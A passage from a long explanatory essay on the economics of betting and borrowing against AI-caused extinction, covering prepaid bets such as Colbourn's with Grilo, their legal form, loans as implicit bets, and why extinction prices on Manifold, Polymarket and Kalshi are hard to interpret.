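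Colbourn prefers to hold cryptocurrency, so he also considered a smart contract, a program that holds digital assets and releases them according to fixed rules. For a bet on extinction, the program can simply pay the optimist on the agreed date. It doesn't need to check whether the world has ended, because the payment wouldn't matter if everyone were dead. Both sides must still trust the code, and the program would need outside data on inflation.

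The larger difficulty is that crypto prices swing widely. To cover €20,000 even if prices halved, Colbourn would have to lock up €40,000 in exchange for a prepayment of €10,000. He pointed out that he would get the excess back, but he could not spend or reinvest any of it before then. A crypto contract therefore makes sense only for holdings he intended to leave alone.

Making both payments as donations has been the most practical arrangement, although it doesn't guarantee repayment. Colbourn says it makes trust easier. Grilo was used to giving away several thousand dollars a year, so sending money to an organisation felt like another large donation and was easier to justify to his family. Colbourn's altruistic purpose also made Grilo more confident of repayment than he would have been with someone who wanted the money for a last holiday. If Colbourn defaults, though, Grilo will have given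 €10,000 to a cause he no longer considers the best use of his money.

### A bet, a loan or a gift

Whether a court would enforce the agreement depends on what the parties call it and where they live. Courts in many places refuse to enforce gambling debts, and Virginia, where Caplan teaches, makes wagering contracts void by statute. But Colbourn's rental house is in England, where, under the Gambling Act 2005, a contract's connection with gambling does not in itself prevent a court from enforcing it.

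The parties could also write the deal as a loan with a single unconditional repayment. The payments would be the same as in a prepaid bet, because nobody performs any contract after human extinction. This might get round a ban on wagers, but lending law would then apply. New York, for example, limits interest on most private loans to individuals to 16% a year, and a lender who charges more can lose the right to any repayment. Colbourn's deals are equivalent to borrowing at about 21% a year, even before the adjustment for inflation. England has no general limit of this kind, but its courts can change the terms of a credit agreement that is unfair to an individual borrower.

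In England, using a house as security through a legal mortgage requires a deed and an entry at the Land Registry, and a lender with a second charge is paid only after the first lender. Anyone who lends against homes as a business also needs authorisation. A private optimist who makes one bet probably wouldn't need it, but one who offered such bets to many people might. Legal costs could easily use up the profit on €20,000, so a mortgage makes more sense near the top of Colbourn's range.

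The 2025 deal took the form of a gift. Courts generally will not enforce a promise to make a gift, because the recipient has given nothing in return. English law and several systems descended from it make an exception for promises in a deed, a formal document signed by the giver in front of a witness. bruce published a template for a deed in which the giver promises to donate if enough people are still alive. He saw legal enforceability as a bottleneck for such arrangements and hoped a template would lead to more of them, but warned that it guaranteed nothing. A court might still decide that the two supposed gifts were an exchange and treat them as a loan or a wager.

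### Why Colbourn accepts, and what his motives hide

Several of Grilo's readers thought Colbourn had made a mistake, and some said that a loan would have been cheaper. One wrote that no beliefs could make the bet rational for Colbourn. Financially, the bet was close to neutral. Colbourn put the chance that extinction would cancel his debt at about 50%, so he expected to repay about €10,000 for the €10,000 that PauseAI received. Grilo thought Colbourn expected a small loss, because Colbourn's median date for extinction fell slightly after January 2028. At a discount rate of 2% a year, a pessimist breaks even on these terms if the probability of extinction is 46%. Because the expected gain or loss was so small, Colbourn's other motives could easily determine whether the bet was worthwhile for him.

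Colbourn cared most about reducing the danger, and he believed that money given to PauseAI in 2024 would do far more than twice as much good as the same money in 2028. If one euro spent on campaigning now does as much good as three later, borrowing one and repaying two is a good deal whether or not extinction cancels the debt. His willingness to bet therefore shows that he values early campaigning, but it doesn't show how likely he thinks extinction is, because someone who put it at 10% could value early campaigning just as much. The argument also doesn't solve the lock-up problem, because a campaigner who must set aside €20,000 of spendable money could have donated it instead.

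Colbourn also hoped to profit from his investments, which he expected to more than double over the period if humanity survived, through a successful start-up or a further rise in cryptocurrency prices. If he would otherwise have sold €10,000 of cryptocurrency to make the donation himself, the bet lets him keep it. If its value doubles after inflation, he can repay Grilo and break even, and if it triples, he is €10,000 ahead. If it only holds its value, he must find another €10,000 elsewhere. An investor who expected the same returns could accept these terms even if he thought extinction was impossible.

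Even the deadline is a poor guide to Colbourn's views, because it suggests he expected catastrophe sooner than he did. Colbourn said he had made an exception on timing to get the first bet of its kind agreed, and would have been more comfortable with five years.

Colbourn said, though, that his main motive was to signal how seriously he took the danger. Caplan and Yudkowsky had already made a small bet, so he wanted a sum large enough to attract attention. He hoped to bet against someone who dismissed the whole problem, ideally an "effective accelerationist", who wants AI to develop as fast as possible. Most offers, however, came from effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with its time and money, and some of them also worried about AI. One self-described "AI-concerned" reader offered to bet up to $10,000 against extinction by the end of 2027. With a return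 of 21% a year, the bet could appeal even to people who were not very optimistic.

A critic in the same discussion thought it slightly harmful to present a bet as a judgement about the facts while expecting to lose money and make up for it with publicity for a cause. The critic gave a worse example, the investor Balaji Srinivasan's 2023 bet that Bitcoin would reach $1 million within 90 days, which Srinivasan conceded. Another reader agreed that using bets as signals makes them less informative about what people believe. Colbourn denied that he expected to lose money, citing the chance of extinction and his investments.

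The critic commended Colbourn for being unusually open about his purpose, but observers still have to guess how much the publicity is worth to him. If he valued it at €4,000, his break-even probability in the Grilo bet, ignoring interest, would fall from 50% to 30%. At €10,000 it would fall to zero. Colbourn was willing to risk a substantial sum to get people to worry about AI, which is some evidence of sincerity, but the bet does not reveal the probability he had in mind.

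Colbourn eventually bet with Caplan, who was the sort of dismissive opponent he had wanted. The $500 debt is small enough for reputation to secure it. But because losing would cost so little, the bet is a much weaker sign of conviction than the one with Grilo.

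## Ordinary loans as bets on catastrophe

Colbourn agreed to pay Grilo about 21% a year above inflation, and several readers asked why he had not borrowed from a bank instead. Extinction would cancel a bank loan just as it would cancel a bet. Anyone who borrows believing that the world will end before repayment is due has therefore already taken the pessimist's side of a bet, whether or not the lender knows it.

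### The same payments under another name

A prepaid bet with a repayment multiple of 2 over ten years has the same payments, on the same dates, as a loan at 7.18% a year with nothing due until the end. As iter.ca points out, some lenders already offer this as a balloon loan, where most or all of the repayment is due at the end. In the more common version, the borrower pays interest along the way and only the amount borrowed at the end.

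The difference matters to a pessimist. The figures below are for $100 borrowed for ten years at 7.18%, with one payment a year. In the third column, the world ends just after the fifth payment date.

| Type of loan | Annual payment | Total paid if the world ends after five years | Total paid if the world survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal instalments | $14.35 | $71.77 | $143.55 |
| Interest only, then the original sum | $7.18 | $35.89 | $171.77 |
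| Everything at the end | none | nothing | $200 |

A pessimist wants a balloon loan, with everything due at the end, but a cautious lender prefers instalments, which recover part of the money even if the borrower defaults halfway through. A balloon lender depends on the borrower staying solvent for the whole ten years, so most balloon loans are mortgages on land. These loans contributed to the 2008 financial crisis, and fewer banks have offered them since, but smaller institutions still do, according to iter.ca.

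### When a loan beats a bet

Let *b* be the real interest rate at which a pessimist can borrow. As before, *k* is the repayment multiple of the bet and *T* is the number of years. If humanity goes extinct, the pessimist repays nothing in either case. If it survives, each dollar received costs *k* dollars under the bet and (1 + *b*)^*T* dollars under the loan. The loan is therefore better whenever

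(1 + *b*)^*T* < *k*

This condition does not depend on the probability of extinction. A borrower should choose the cheaper debt whether they put that probability at 1% or 99%. If pessimists could borrow as much as they liked, optimists would have to match the banks' terms to attract them, and the repayment multiple would reflect only the cost of borrowing.

The bets adjust repayment for inflation and most bank loans don't, so a comparison between them has to account for it. Caplan's 2017 bet with Yudkowsky costs Yudkowsky 5.5% a year after inflation. If prices rise by 2.5% a year, a fixed-rate loan below about 8.1% would have been cheaper. But few banks would lend to an individual for 13 years at that rate without security, so the bet may have been as good a loan as Yudkowsky could find.

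Colbourn's terms are easier to criticise. In the comments on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*, the AI safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman told Colbourn that he had made a bad bet, because he could have borrowed 10,000, given it to PauseAI and paid back about 15,000 four years later, at 10.7% annual interest. Stein-Perlman added that if Colbourn couldn't get such a loan, Grilo should worry about whether Colbourn would have the cash to settle. Stein-Perlman thought the market for such a bet was in effect the market for four-year personal loans.

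Colbourn said he could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10% a year. At that rate, a €10,000 loan would grow to about €14,200 over the 3.67 years of the bet, compared with the €20,000 he owes Grilo. Inflation would widen the gap. If American prices rise by 3% a year, he will have to pay Grilo about €22,300, while the loan debt would still be €14,200, or about €12,700 at 2024 prices. He warned that the loan's rate might rise above 15%, but even at 15% throughout, he would owe the lender only €16,700.

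A reader named Jason suggested that Colbourn use a home equity line of credit, under which a bank lends against the part of a house that the owner has already paid for. Colbourn replied that he had applied unsuccessfully for a mortgage on his rental property. He said banks looked only at income, even if an applicant had millions in assets, and his income was small and irregular. His remaining option was Aave, a lending service that runs on smart contracts and accepts cryptocurrency as security. He already had one loan there and could have extended it.

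The gap between 10% and 21% does not prove that Colbourn overpaid, because Aave sells a borrower's collateral if its price falls too far, whereas Grilo took no collateral and relied on Colbourn's word. An unsecured loan to a man without a stable income is a fairer comparison, and it might well cost 20% a year if anyone offered it. Another suggestion was for Colbourn to sell $20,000 of investments, keep half the proceeds, and put the other half into a fund that uses borrowed money to double its exposure. He would then have $10,000 to spend and still have $20,000 of exposure to the market. But a 50% fall would wipe out his money in the fund, and he thought such a fall quite possible.

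A pessimist who can borrow cheaply can still have reason to bet. The bet should be compared with the next loan available, and each further loan usually costs more than the last. It makes sense to borrow from the bank until its next loan would cost as much as the bet, and then to take the bet as well. Colbourn also preferred the bet because it would attract publicity that a loan would not.

### Loans that depend on when AI arrives

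An ordinary lender still expects repayment if AI transforms the economy without killing anyone. Suppose a pessimist sees a 20% chance of extinction within five years, a 40% chance that everyone survives but AI does most paid work, and a 40% chance that little changes. A bank that wants $1.40 back for each dollar will collect unless everyone is dead, so the pessimist expects to repay $1.12 on average. If a lender agreed to cancel the debt if advanced AI arrived, the pessimist would repay only if little changed, and could promise up to $2.80 at the same expected cost. The pessimist would also avoid owing money just after losing a job to AI.

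Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, has made a small deal of this kind. Another LessWrong user paid him $1,000, and he owes $1,100, adjusted for inflation, if artificial general intelligence (AGI) does not exist in mid-2030. Ramana Kumar will judge whether there is convincing evidence that it does. The extra $100 over eight years is real interest of about 1.2% a year. A lender who could earn 2% elsewhere would want about $1,172 back even if AGI were impossible, so this lender was presumably paying for a public record of the disagreement. Kokotajlo could have accepted these terms without expecting AGI to arrive at all.

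A larger offer made to Grilo was more informative because it stated the two parts of the price separately. Grilo would have paid $50,000 and received about $75,000 if AI could not do the work of a typical senior software engineer by 2031. The repayment was the original sum plus interest at 4.5% a year, with the total increased by a fifth to cover the chance that the borrower would owe nothing. That increase exactly compensates a lender who thinks AI has a one-in-six chance of meeting the standard by 2031. Grilo declined because the sum was a large share of his savings, he wanted a higher interest rate, and he agreed that AI would largely automate software engineering by then.

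Kokotajlo sees little use in such deals. In *How can I bet on short timelines*, where "timelines" are forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, he gave a 50% chance that the world would pass a point of no return by 2030, roughly the moment after which people can no longer prevent a bad outcome. He wants money to prevent that outcome, so a payment after that moment would be worth nothing to him, even if everyone were still alive and money could still buy things. The optimist can solve this by paying in advance, but Kokotajlo then preferred an ordinary low-interest loan, however good the odds of the bet.

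One reader proposed that Kokotajlo take $100 immediately and repay $1,000 in 2035. Kokotajlo answered that he had already done something similar, but that he would owe only about $130 on a $100 loan. Over 15 years, repaying $1,000 implies interest of 16.6% a year, compared with 1.8% for $130. A rate of 1.8% would be very low for an unsecured loan of that length, so his comparison makes borrowing look easier than it is for most people. He has also mentioned a $1,000 bet with Tobias Baumann, who studies how to reduce suffering in the long-term future. They made the bet around 2020, and it is due to settle in 2030. Kokotajlo offered to take money from others on similar terms, then wondered whether the paperwork would be worth it.

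Kokotajlo lacked knowledge and capable people to help him, so in *Is this a good way to bet on short timelines?* (2020) he proposed a loan of labour, with no bank involved. Someone who expected AI to take longer would spend a fixed share of their working time on projects of his choice for five years. He would then spend the same share of his time on their projects for the rest of his life, so he would repay more the longer AI took to arrive. If the share were 10% of a 2,000-hour year, he would receive 1,000 hours. He would return 6,000 hours over another 30 years of work, but only 1,000 if AI made work pointless after five.

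Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who expected AI to take longer, said he would refuse. He thought he would achieve perhaps 10 to 100 times less on projects he did not believe in, and that Kokotajlo would do poorly on Shah's projects. A loan of money avoids this loss because a dollar buys the same amount for whoever holds it. Kokotajlo also suggested paying doubters for a recorded two-hour conversation, with the right to a second one later. Shah said he would charge at most $4,000 for the four hours, and Kokotajlo said he might pay it. In this trade the pessimist pays first because he hopes to change the other person's mind while it still matters.

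In a comment on the LessWrong copy of the post, a reader suggested that each bettor stake a percentage of the wealth or influence they have when the question is settled, so that the stakes would keep pace with a transformed world. Kokotajlo replied that he cared little about his influence after that point but would gladly promise some of it in return for influence now.

### Should a sincere pessimist borrow heavily?

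When Caplan announced his bet with Colbourn in 2026, he said he had never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years. He argued that pessimists would obviously borrow this way if they took their view seriously.

To see how much borrowing the view implies, suppose someone earns $50,000 a year after tax and expects to do so for ten years. Extinction, if it happens, comes after year five. In each of the first five years, the person can borrow at a real interest rate of 7% and repay the loan five years later, which means repaying about $1.40 for each dollar borrowed. Suppose also that a 10% rise in spending benefits them equally at any level of spending.

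The example becomes more realistic with interest, a minimum of $25,000 a year for rent and food, and a one-in-five chance that income in the last five years will be only $30,000. With the minimum, the person cares about percentage changes in the money left after rent and food.

| Circumstances | Best annual borrowing at a 10% chance of extinction | Best annual borrowing at a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
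| No interest | $2,600 | $21,400 |
| 7% real interest | none | $11,200 |
| 7% interest and a $25,000 minimum | none | $5,600 |
| The same, with a risk of lower income | none | none |

At a 10% chance of extinction, even modest interest removes the case for borrowing. At 60%, Caplan's criticism has some force if the loan is interest-free. The borrower would spend $71,400 a year at first and $28,600 a year later if they survived. When interest and basic expenses are included, the best amount to borrow falls to about a ninth of income. Under the assumptions in the last row, the 40% chance of living through the later years, possibly on a reduced income, outweighs the pleasure of extra spending now.

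The last row somewhat overstates how little a pessimist would borrow. The formula treats a fall to $25,000 as unbearable, so even someone who put extinction at 99% would borrow only about $3,500 a year. In practice, bankruptcy limits how badly a debtor can end up, so a near-certain pessimist who did not mind going bankrupt could borrow far more. It is fair to put Caplan's question to anyone who claims such certainty and has good credit.

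Borrowing is even less attractive to people who may have more years left to live. For example, a person might have $5 million in savings and future earnings to spend over 50 years, and see a 50% chance that the world will end in five years. Even if they could borrow without interest, their best plan would be to spend about $182,000 a year for five years and $91,000 a year afterwards, instead of $100,000 every year. The improvement is worth about as much as a 3% rise in lifetime spending. A modest interest rate, or the trouble of arranging the loans, could easily cancel it.

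The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reached a similar conclusion without the arithmetic in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), where he advises against taking on heavy debt other than a mortgage. One of his reasons, which Colbourn's critics also raised, is that a borrower who intends to repay has gained little to spend. He thinks living as if there were no tomorrow is fun for a week or a month but soon feels empty. And even someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone by 2050 has a good chance of being alive when a ten-year loan falls due.

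He makes an exception for mortgages because they offer long terms at low fixed rates. In *On AI and interest rates*, he reports that he took out a 30-year mortgage at 2.5% in 2021 and has since made more from it than from all his other income. A fixed-rate loan becomes more valuable to the borrower when market rates rise, because new loans cost more. AI made him more eager to borrow and to borrow more, but he says the trade was mostly not about AI, so an outsider could infer almost nothing about his forecast from the mortgage.

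### Other reasons not to borrow

Some people think money spent before extinction counts for little. They reason like card players who "play to their outs", acting as if the card they need will come because nothing they do matters if it doesn't. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the Earth will explode tomorrow, and Alice can take $1 million today if she agrees to hand over a $1.5 million holiday home the day after tomorrow. If the $1 million is worth its full value to her even when the Earth explodes, she gains $250,000 on average, because she gives up the home only half the time. But if she can do nothing worthwhile with the money in a day, she gains nothing when the Earth explodes and loses $500,000 when it doesn't, for an average loss of $250,000.

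The two answers differ only in whether Alice can use the money for something she values before the end. She could hardly do so in one day, but in ten years she would have plenty of time to travel or work less. The card player's rule is therefore a weak defence for someone with a decade left, unless they care only about the long-term future.

Many pessimists care mostly about the future and want money to prevent the catastrophe. This gives some of them a stronger reason to borrow than paying for a holiday would, and Colbourn borrowed for this reason. Others doubt that extra money would help. Kokotajlo said that small sums would not advance his research and that only a great deal more money would make much difference. Mowshowitz adds that cash may be most useful at a critical moment shortly before advanced AI arrives, when a heavily indebted campaigner would have none to spare.

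Campaigners also need people to take them seriously. *You can't really bet on doom* imagines an official avoiding a pessimist who has spent his pension on a farewell tour and a bunker. The essay also cites research in which people who knew they were dying changed their ordinary spending surprisingly little. This is some evidence that habit is stronger than Caplan's argument allows, but it is imperfect because a dying person can leave money to relatives.

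A few pessimists have adjusted their finances. Kokotajlo says his forecasts are the reason his family has not paid off its student loans, and that he bought a car on the longest credit available when he could have paid cash. He would take a $10,000 low-interest loan if someone offered him one, but he dislikes the work of finding it. This is far from massive borrowing, but it fits the modest amounts in the example.

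Saving less is often easier than borrowing, since it requires no lender and leaves no debt. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares, president of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has stopped saving for retirement. Soares thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left. He could still have savings outside his 401(k), an American workplace pension account, but his decision is a counterexample to the complaint that pessimists live exactly like everyone else.

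*How much money should we be saving for retirement* proposes that less certain people estimate the chance that transformative AI will not arrive before they retire, and save that percentage of what they would otherwise save. Someone who puts the chance at 40% would save 40% as much. The best figure for that person is 50%, under the spending assumption above and with no interest, 40 years of work and 20 of retirement. The rule cuts saving slightly too far because it ignores that a dollar matters more to a poorer pensioner. Both figures also depend on savings being useless once transformative AI arrives, but someone who lost a job to AI might need them badly.

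### What lenders and borrowers have reason to do

Most people could not borrow the sums Caplan has in mind. Andy Jones, who answered Kokotajlo's first question, noted that lenders will usually advance only slightly more than a borrower's collateral is worth, because they expect to lose anything beyond it. Companies that need money for risky projects sell shares, which give investors part of any profit. Jones thought an individual pessimist could do something similar only by starting a business that profits from AI, or by persuading a charitable funder that the work would make the world safer. The funder would require a plan as well as a forecast.

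In a comment on Kokotajlo's second post, Linch suggested borrowing from other effective altruists against future income if banks refused to lend. Lenders who know the borrower might accept less security, but they would rely on earnings that the borrower expects AI to interrupt. Widespread borrowing would also raise interest rates for everyone, as Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue.

An unsecured loan also benefits the borrower in disasters much smaller than extinction. Personal bankruptcy can cancel the debt, and very high inflation can make a fixed repayment trivial, whereas the pessimist in an inflation-adjusted bet would still owe the optimist the full purchasing power. This gives a borrower with few assets an incentive to spend everything and let the lender bear the loss. Borrowing with no intention of repaying if the world survives is fraud, but a borrower who intends to repay and expects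 that extinction may prevent it isn't deceiving the lender.

A bank can ignore the chance of extinction, as Caplan could when choosing between his bet and a bond. It sets the interest rate by the borrower's income, collateral and repayment history. A pessimist therefore pays the same rate as anyone else with similar finances, and the loan is not evidence that borrower and lender disagree about the risk. For example, outsiders know why Kokotajlo kept his student loans only because he told them.

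## Long-dated contracts and forecasts on extinction

Outsiders can only guess what each side of a private bet or bank loan believes. A public market on extinction seems more informative, because many people can trade in it and anyone can see the price. Manifold, a website where people trade with a play currency called mana, has hosted several such markets. The main one is on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030. A "yes" share pays one mana if it does and a "no" share pays one mana if it doesn't, so the site displays a "yes" price of 0.07 mana as a 7% chance.

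### Two prices for one event

In September 2024, Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* listed this market at 7% among its related questions, along with a second market on the same event at 12%. A note said the second market would be cancelled in 2027. By January 2025, the first market had fallen to 4%, according to the list beside Manifold's *Public opinion, late 2025*.

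When Manifold cancels a market, the traders get their stakes back. This changes who can profit without changing the danger from AI. In the first market, only buyers of "no" can profit, and they collect in 2030 if humanity survives. In the second, nobody can profit, because either AI kills everyone before the cancellation or all the stakes are returned. Traders who thought 12% was far too high therefore had nothing to gain by correcting it. This probably explains some of the five-point gap, though a few enthusiasts with play money could also have caused it.

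Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030* covers extinction from any cause. It settles as "no" if even one human is alive on 1 January 2030. Survivors in a mine shaft would count, which they would not in Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky. Humans must be biological, so holders of "yes" could collect only if people survived only as copies in computers by then and Manifold was still running, a possibility that a trader called jack pointed out.

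Extinction from any cause must be at least as likely as extinction from AI alone. But jack noted that the market on all causes had the lower price, and he blamed this partly on the traders' incentives. Suppose "yes" costs 10 cents in the market on all causes and 14 cents in the market on AI. If these were ordinary markets, a trader would buy "yes" on all causes for 10 cents and "no" on AI for 86 cents. The pair would cost 96 cents and pay at least $1, so traders would keep buying until the market on all causes no longer had the lower price. With extinction, a trader can't use the payout from "yes", so it makes more sense to buy only the "no", and nobody has a financial reason to raise the price that is too low.

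Forecasts without trading can be just as inconsistent when no answer will ever prove them wrong. On Metaculus, a site that scores forecasters instead of paying them, jack found five forecasts that together describe a route to extinction:

- a 50% chance of weak artificial general intelligence by the start of 2027;
- a 48% chance of superintelligence within three years after that;
- a 50% chance that the change goes badly;
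- a 75% chance that an AI catastrophe which kills a tenth of humanity kills at least 95%;
- a 40% chance that so large a loss ends in extinction.

Multiplying them gives 3.6% for this decade alone. He thought the true figure was higher, because each step makes the next more likely. Yet Metaculus forecasters who were asked directly about extinction gave it only a 1.4% chance by 2100.

### Why anyone buys a share that cannot pay

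A trader can profit from a "yes" share by selling it before the deadline. Someone who buys at 4 cents and sells at 9 cents after alarming news can still spend the 5-cent gain. The next owner can do the same, but whoever holds the share last gets nothing, whether or not humanity survives. If every trader cared only about money and thought this through, the last one would refuse to buy, so the one before would have nobody to sell to, and so on back to the first buyer. The price stays above zero because some people buy for other reasons, or expect that others will.

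Play money makes it easier to trade for those other reasons. Mana can't be withdrawn as cash, although AI Impacts noted in an older description that users could donate it to charity. A trader can spend mana on "yes" just to register an opinion, without affecting their household budget. Manifold has also offered automatic interest-free loans on traders' stakes. Like the borrower with a balloon loan, a pessimist could borrow mana against a market that closes after they expect the world to end, and never repay it. However, they could only use the borrowed mana to make more bets.

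Some questions make it obvious that these prices resemble poll results. Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* lists a market on how AI would kill everyone, if it did. The leading answer was that AI would slowly monopolise resources, and the second was an engineered pandemic. A commenter called such markets "mana-weighted polls", since in many of them traders can't benefit from being right. Unlike in an ordinary poll, people with more mana have more influence on the result, and the views of people who don't want to make a hopeless trade aren't counted.

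### What the waiting costs

Buyers of "no" can profit, but they may have to wait years for the payout. *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* compares Manifold's extinction prices to opinion polls partly because traders can earn better annual returns in other markets. In January 2025, a buyer of "no" at 96 cents stood to make 4 cents in five years, a return of about 0.8% a year. Accrue's *Manifold Creator* showed the 2100 version of the question at 14% in June 2026, with 814 traders. At that price, someone who was certain of survival would earn about 0.2% a year by waiting until the end of the century.

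The same problem would be worse with real money. If a trader can safely earn 4% a year elsewhere, $1 due in five years is worth at most 82 cents today, even if payment is certain. That trader won't buy "no" at 90 cents. The "yes" price could therefore be as high as 18 cents without giving even someone certain that humanity will survive a reason to bring it down. It could also be near zero when traders thought extinction was likely, because "yes" is worthless to them. So the price is neither a maximum nor a minimum for the probability of extinction.

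Outside estimates suggest that the Manifold price was too high. Harford (2026) reports in *The problem with P(doom)* that the AI systems used as forecasters by a project called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people by 2030 below 0.5%. Manifold's 4% for the death of everyone was at least eight times as high. The two numbers come from different years, and the AI forecasters may be wrong, but the long wait alone could explain a gap of that size.

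### The price of a survival contract

A "no" share on extinction is an example of a survival contract, a claim that pays a fixed sum on a future date if humanity still exists then. Its price depends on both the risk and the cost of waiting. As with prepaid bets, *q* is the buyer's probability of extinction, *r* the annual price of waiting and *T* the number of years. If the seller is sure to pay, $1 is worth

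(1 − *q*) / (1 + *r*)^*T*

A contract that pays $1 in ten years is worth about 68 cents today if there is no risk and the interest rate is 4%. *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science* (Wright, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10%. If the chance is exactly 10%, the contract is worth about 61 cents. A buyer who saw no risk but wanted a return of 5.1% a year would pay the same price.

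| Extinction risk over ten years | Price of $1 at a 4% rate | Rate that gives the same price with no risk |
|---|---|---|
| none | 68 cents | 4.0% |
| 1% | 67 cents | 4.1% |
| 10% | 61 cents | 5.1% |
| 25% | 51 cents | 7.0% |
| 50% | 34 cents | 11.5% |

Raising the risk of extinction from zero to 1% lowers the price by only a cent. An ordinary change in interest rates could easily hide that drop, even though the added risk would matter a great deal to anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction.

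To tell extinction risk from impatience, an observer needs to compare the contract with an asset that the two affect differently. A ten-year government bond doesn't work for this, because it also pays only if people survive. For the same reason, the 4% in the formula must measure the buyer's preference for spending now over later. A rate taken from the bond market might already include the extinction risk.

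A shorter survival contract can sometimes help distinguish impatience from fear of catastrophe. Suppose everyone agrees that the next five years are safe and that the 10% risk, if there is one, falls entirely in the five years after them. A buyer who believed in the risk and wanted a 4% annual return would pay 82 cents for a five-year contract, while a buyer who saw no risk but wanted 5.1% would pay 78 cents. A price of 82 cents would therefore suggest fear of a later catastrophe, and a price of 78 cents would suggest impatience. But if the risk is spread evenly over the decade, both buyers would pay 78 cents, and the price can't distinguish them. Prices could also look as if buyers feared a later catastrophe when they only expected to need a higher annual return after the fifth year.

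People who disagree enough can still trade, even if outsiders can't interpret the price. If two traders both discount at 4% a year, one who sees a 1% risk values the contract at 67 cents and one who sees a 50% risk values it at 34 cents. If the pessimist sells it to the optimist for 50 cents, they have made a prepaid bet with a repayment multiple of 2. A market would add standard terms, a choice of partners and the chance to leave early by selling the contract.

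### Why exchanges turn it back into a plain bet

A stranger who buys the contract needs some assurance that the seller will pay. Polymarket, a large exchange that runs on cryptocurrency, provides this by locking up the full payout. Polymarket's *Positions & Tokens* explains that a trader deposits $1 and receives one "yes" token and one "no" token. The winning token later pays $1, and the trader can sell either token at any time before the market settles.

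Full collateral protects the optimist but removes the point of the trade for the pessimist. To sell a survival contract, the pessimist must deposit $1, keep the "yes" token and sell the "no" token. If "no" sells for 93 cents, the pessimist has paid a net 7 cents for a token that pays out only if humanity goes extinct, when the money is useless. Unlike in a prepaid bet, the pessimist gets no cash to spend before then.

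Such a market struggles to start. Each pair of "yes" and "no" tokens requires a dollar of collateral, so their prices must add up to a dollar. At a 4% interest rate, an optimist who sees no risk of extinction will pay at most 68 cents for a "no" token that settles in ten years. Someone else must pay the other 32 cents for a "yes" token that can never benefit them. If people with other motives bought it, a naive reader would infer a 32% chance of extinction from the price, even though every optimist thought extinction impossible. If the optimists saw a 10% risk, they would pay 61 cents and the reader would infer a 39% chance.

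Exchanges can reduce this distortion by paying interest while traders wait. Kalshi, an American exchange, pays 3.5% a year on cash and open positions. Interest accrues daily on the latest market value of the trader's holdings. Only eligible users in the United States with an average monthly balance of at least $250 receive it. Kalshi can change the rate at any time, and it was 4.05% when the exchange introduced interest on positions.

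If Kalshi pays 3.5% interest, an optimist who could earn 4% elsewhere loses only half a percentage point a year by waiting. Ignoring the risk of extinction, they could pay about 95 cents for a ten-year "no" share, instead of 68 cents without interest. This assumes Kalshi keeps paying 3.5% for a decade, which it has not promised. Someone with $100 on the exchange would receive no interest, and over three years would give up the nearly $11 they could have earned at 3.5%.

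Polymarket also pays 4% a year on some positions, but only in markets that it selects. In March 2026, the selected markets covered American elections, the possible departure of several national leaders, and a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine. None was about AI or extinction. Polymarket funded the payments from its own treasury and reserved the right to change the rate or cap the total.

Interest can't make an extinction price informative, however. Without interest, the long wait can make the price of "yes" much too high. If an exchange paid exactly what traders could earn elsewhere, savers would face Caplan's choice between a bet on survival and a bond. The risk of extinction cancels out in that choice, so they would buy "no" until it cost almost $1. "Yes" would then cost almost nothing because it is worthless, whatever the risk of extinction.

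### When the platform closes first

A market that must settle in ten years also depends on its operator lasting that long, and lawsuits can threaten that. In October 2026, Utah's attorney general sued Kalshi over alleged illegal gambling (Gil, 2026, *Utah Wants Millions From 'Back-Alley Gambling Den' Kalshi*). The state wants the court to bar Kalshi from offering wagers in Utah and to require location checks that keep residents out. If orders like this spread, people with long-dated positions might have to sell them years early at whatever price they could get.

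A question can also disappear while its platform survives. *A Manifold Market "Leaked" the AI Extinction Statement* describes how the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, asked for a Manifold market to be deleted because it had revealed the center's plans for a public statement on AI risk. The request was unrelated to the cost of extinction bets, but a trader who had waited five years for a question to settle would be hurt by its removal whatever the reason.

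These failures tend to hurt one side more than the other. Suppose two people bet $100 each at even odds on whether a forecasting site will have recognised superintelligent AI by the end of 2028. If the site has closed, reworded the question or not reached a decision, the person who expected early AI loses. Suppose that person believes there is a 50% chance that such AI will exist by then and, if it does, a 20% chance that the site will fail to confirm it in time. Their chance of winning is 40%, so they would lose $20 on average. To break even, they would need to win $150 for each $100 they risk.

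The bettors could agree to cancel the bet if the site closes or changes the question. If every failure to confirm AI cancels the bet, the early forecaster wins 40% of the time, loses 50% of the time and gets the stake back in the remaining 10%. The average loss falls to $10. Some loss remains because failures in this example happen only when AI has arrived, so they cancel only bets the early forecaster would have won. That assumption may be roughly right for AI that disrupts the economy or the internet, but a site that closed for lack of money would cancel losing bets as often as winning ones. The bettors could deal with most ordinary failures by naming a judge and a successor, and by each keeping a copy of the original question.

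The same weakness affects bets on disasters that leave most people alive. In a comment on Manifold's market *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, a user who appears to be Yudkowsky wrote that in most cases where AI killed that many people, it would kill everyone. For "yes" to pay out, AI would have to kill hundreds of millions of people and leave Manifold still operating. He thought this would most likely happen if someone used an AI that was less than superintelligent to create a pandemic.

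### Tickets to a refuge

Money might be useless after a nuclear war or an engineered plague, so Hanson's *Refuge Markets* proposes that speculators trade tickets to shelters built to survive a catastrophe. A place in a stocked and guarded shelter could then be the most valuable thing a person owned. A pessimist who holds a ticket would benefit from being right, at least if the shelter survives.

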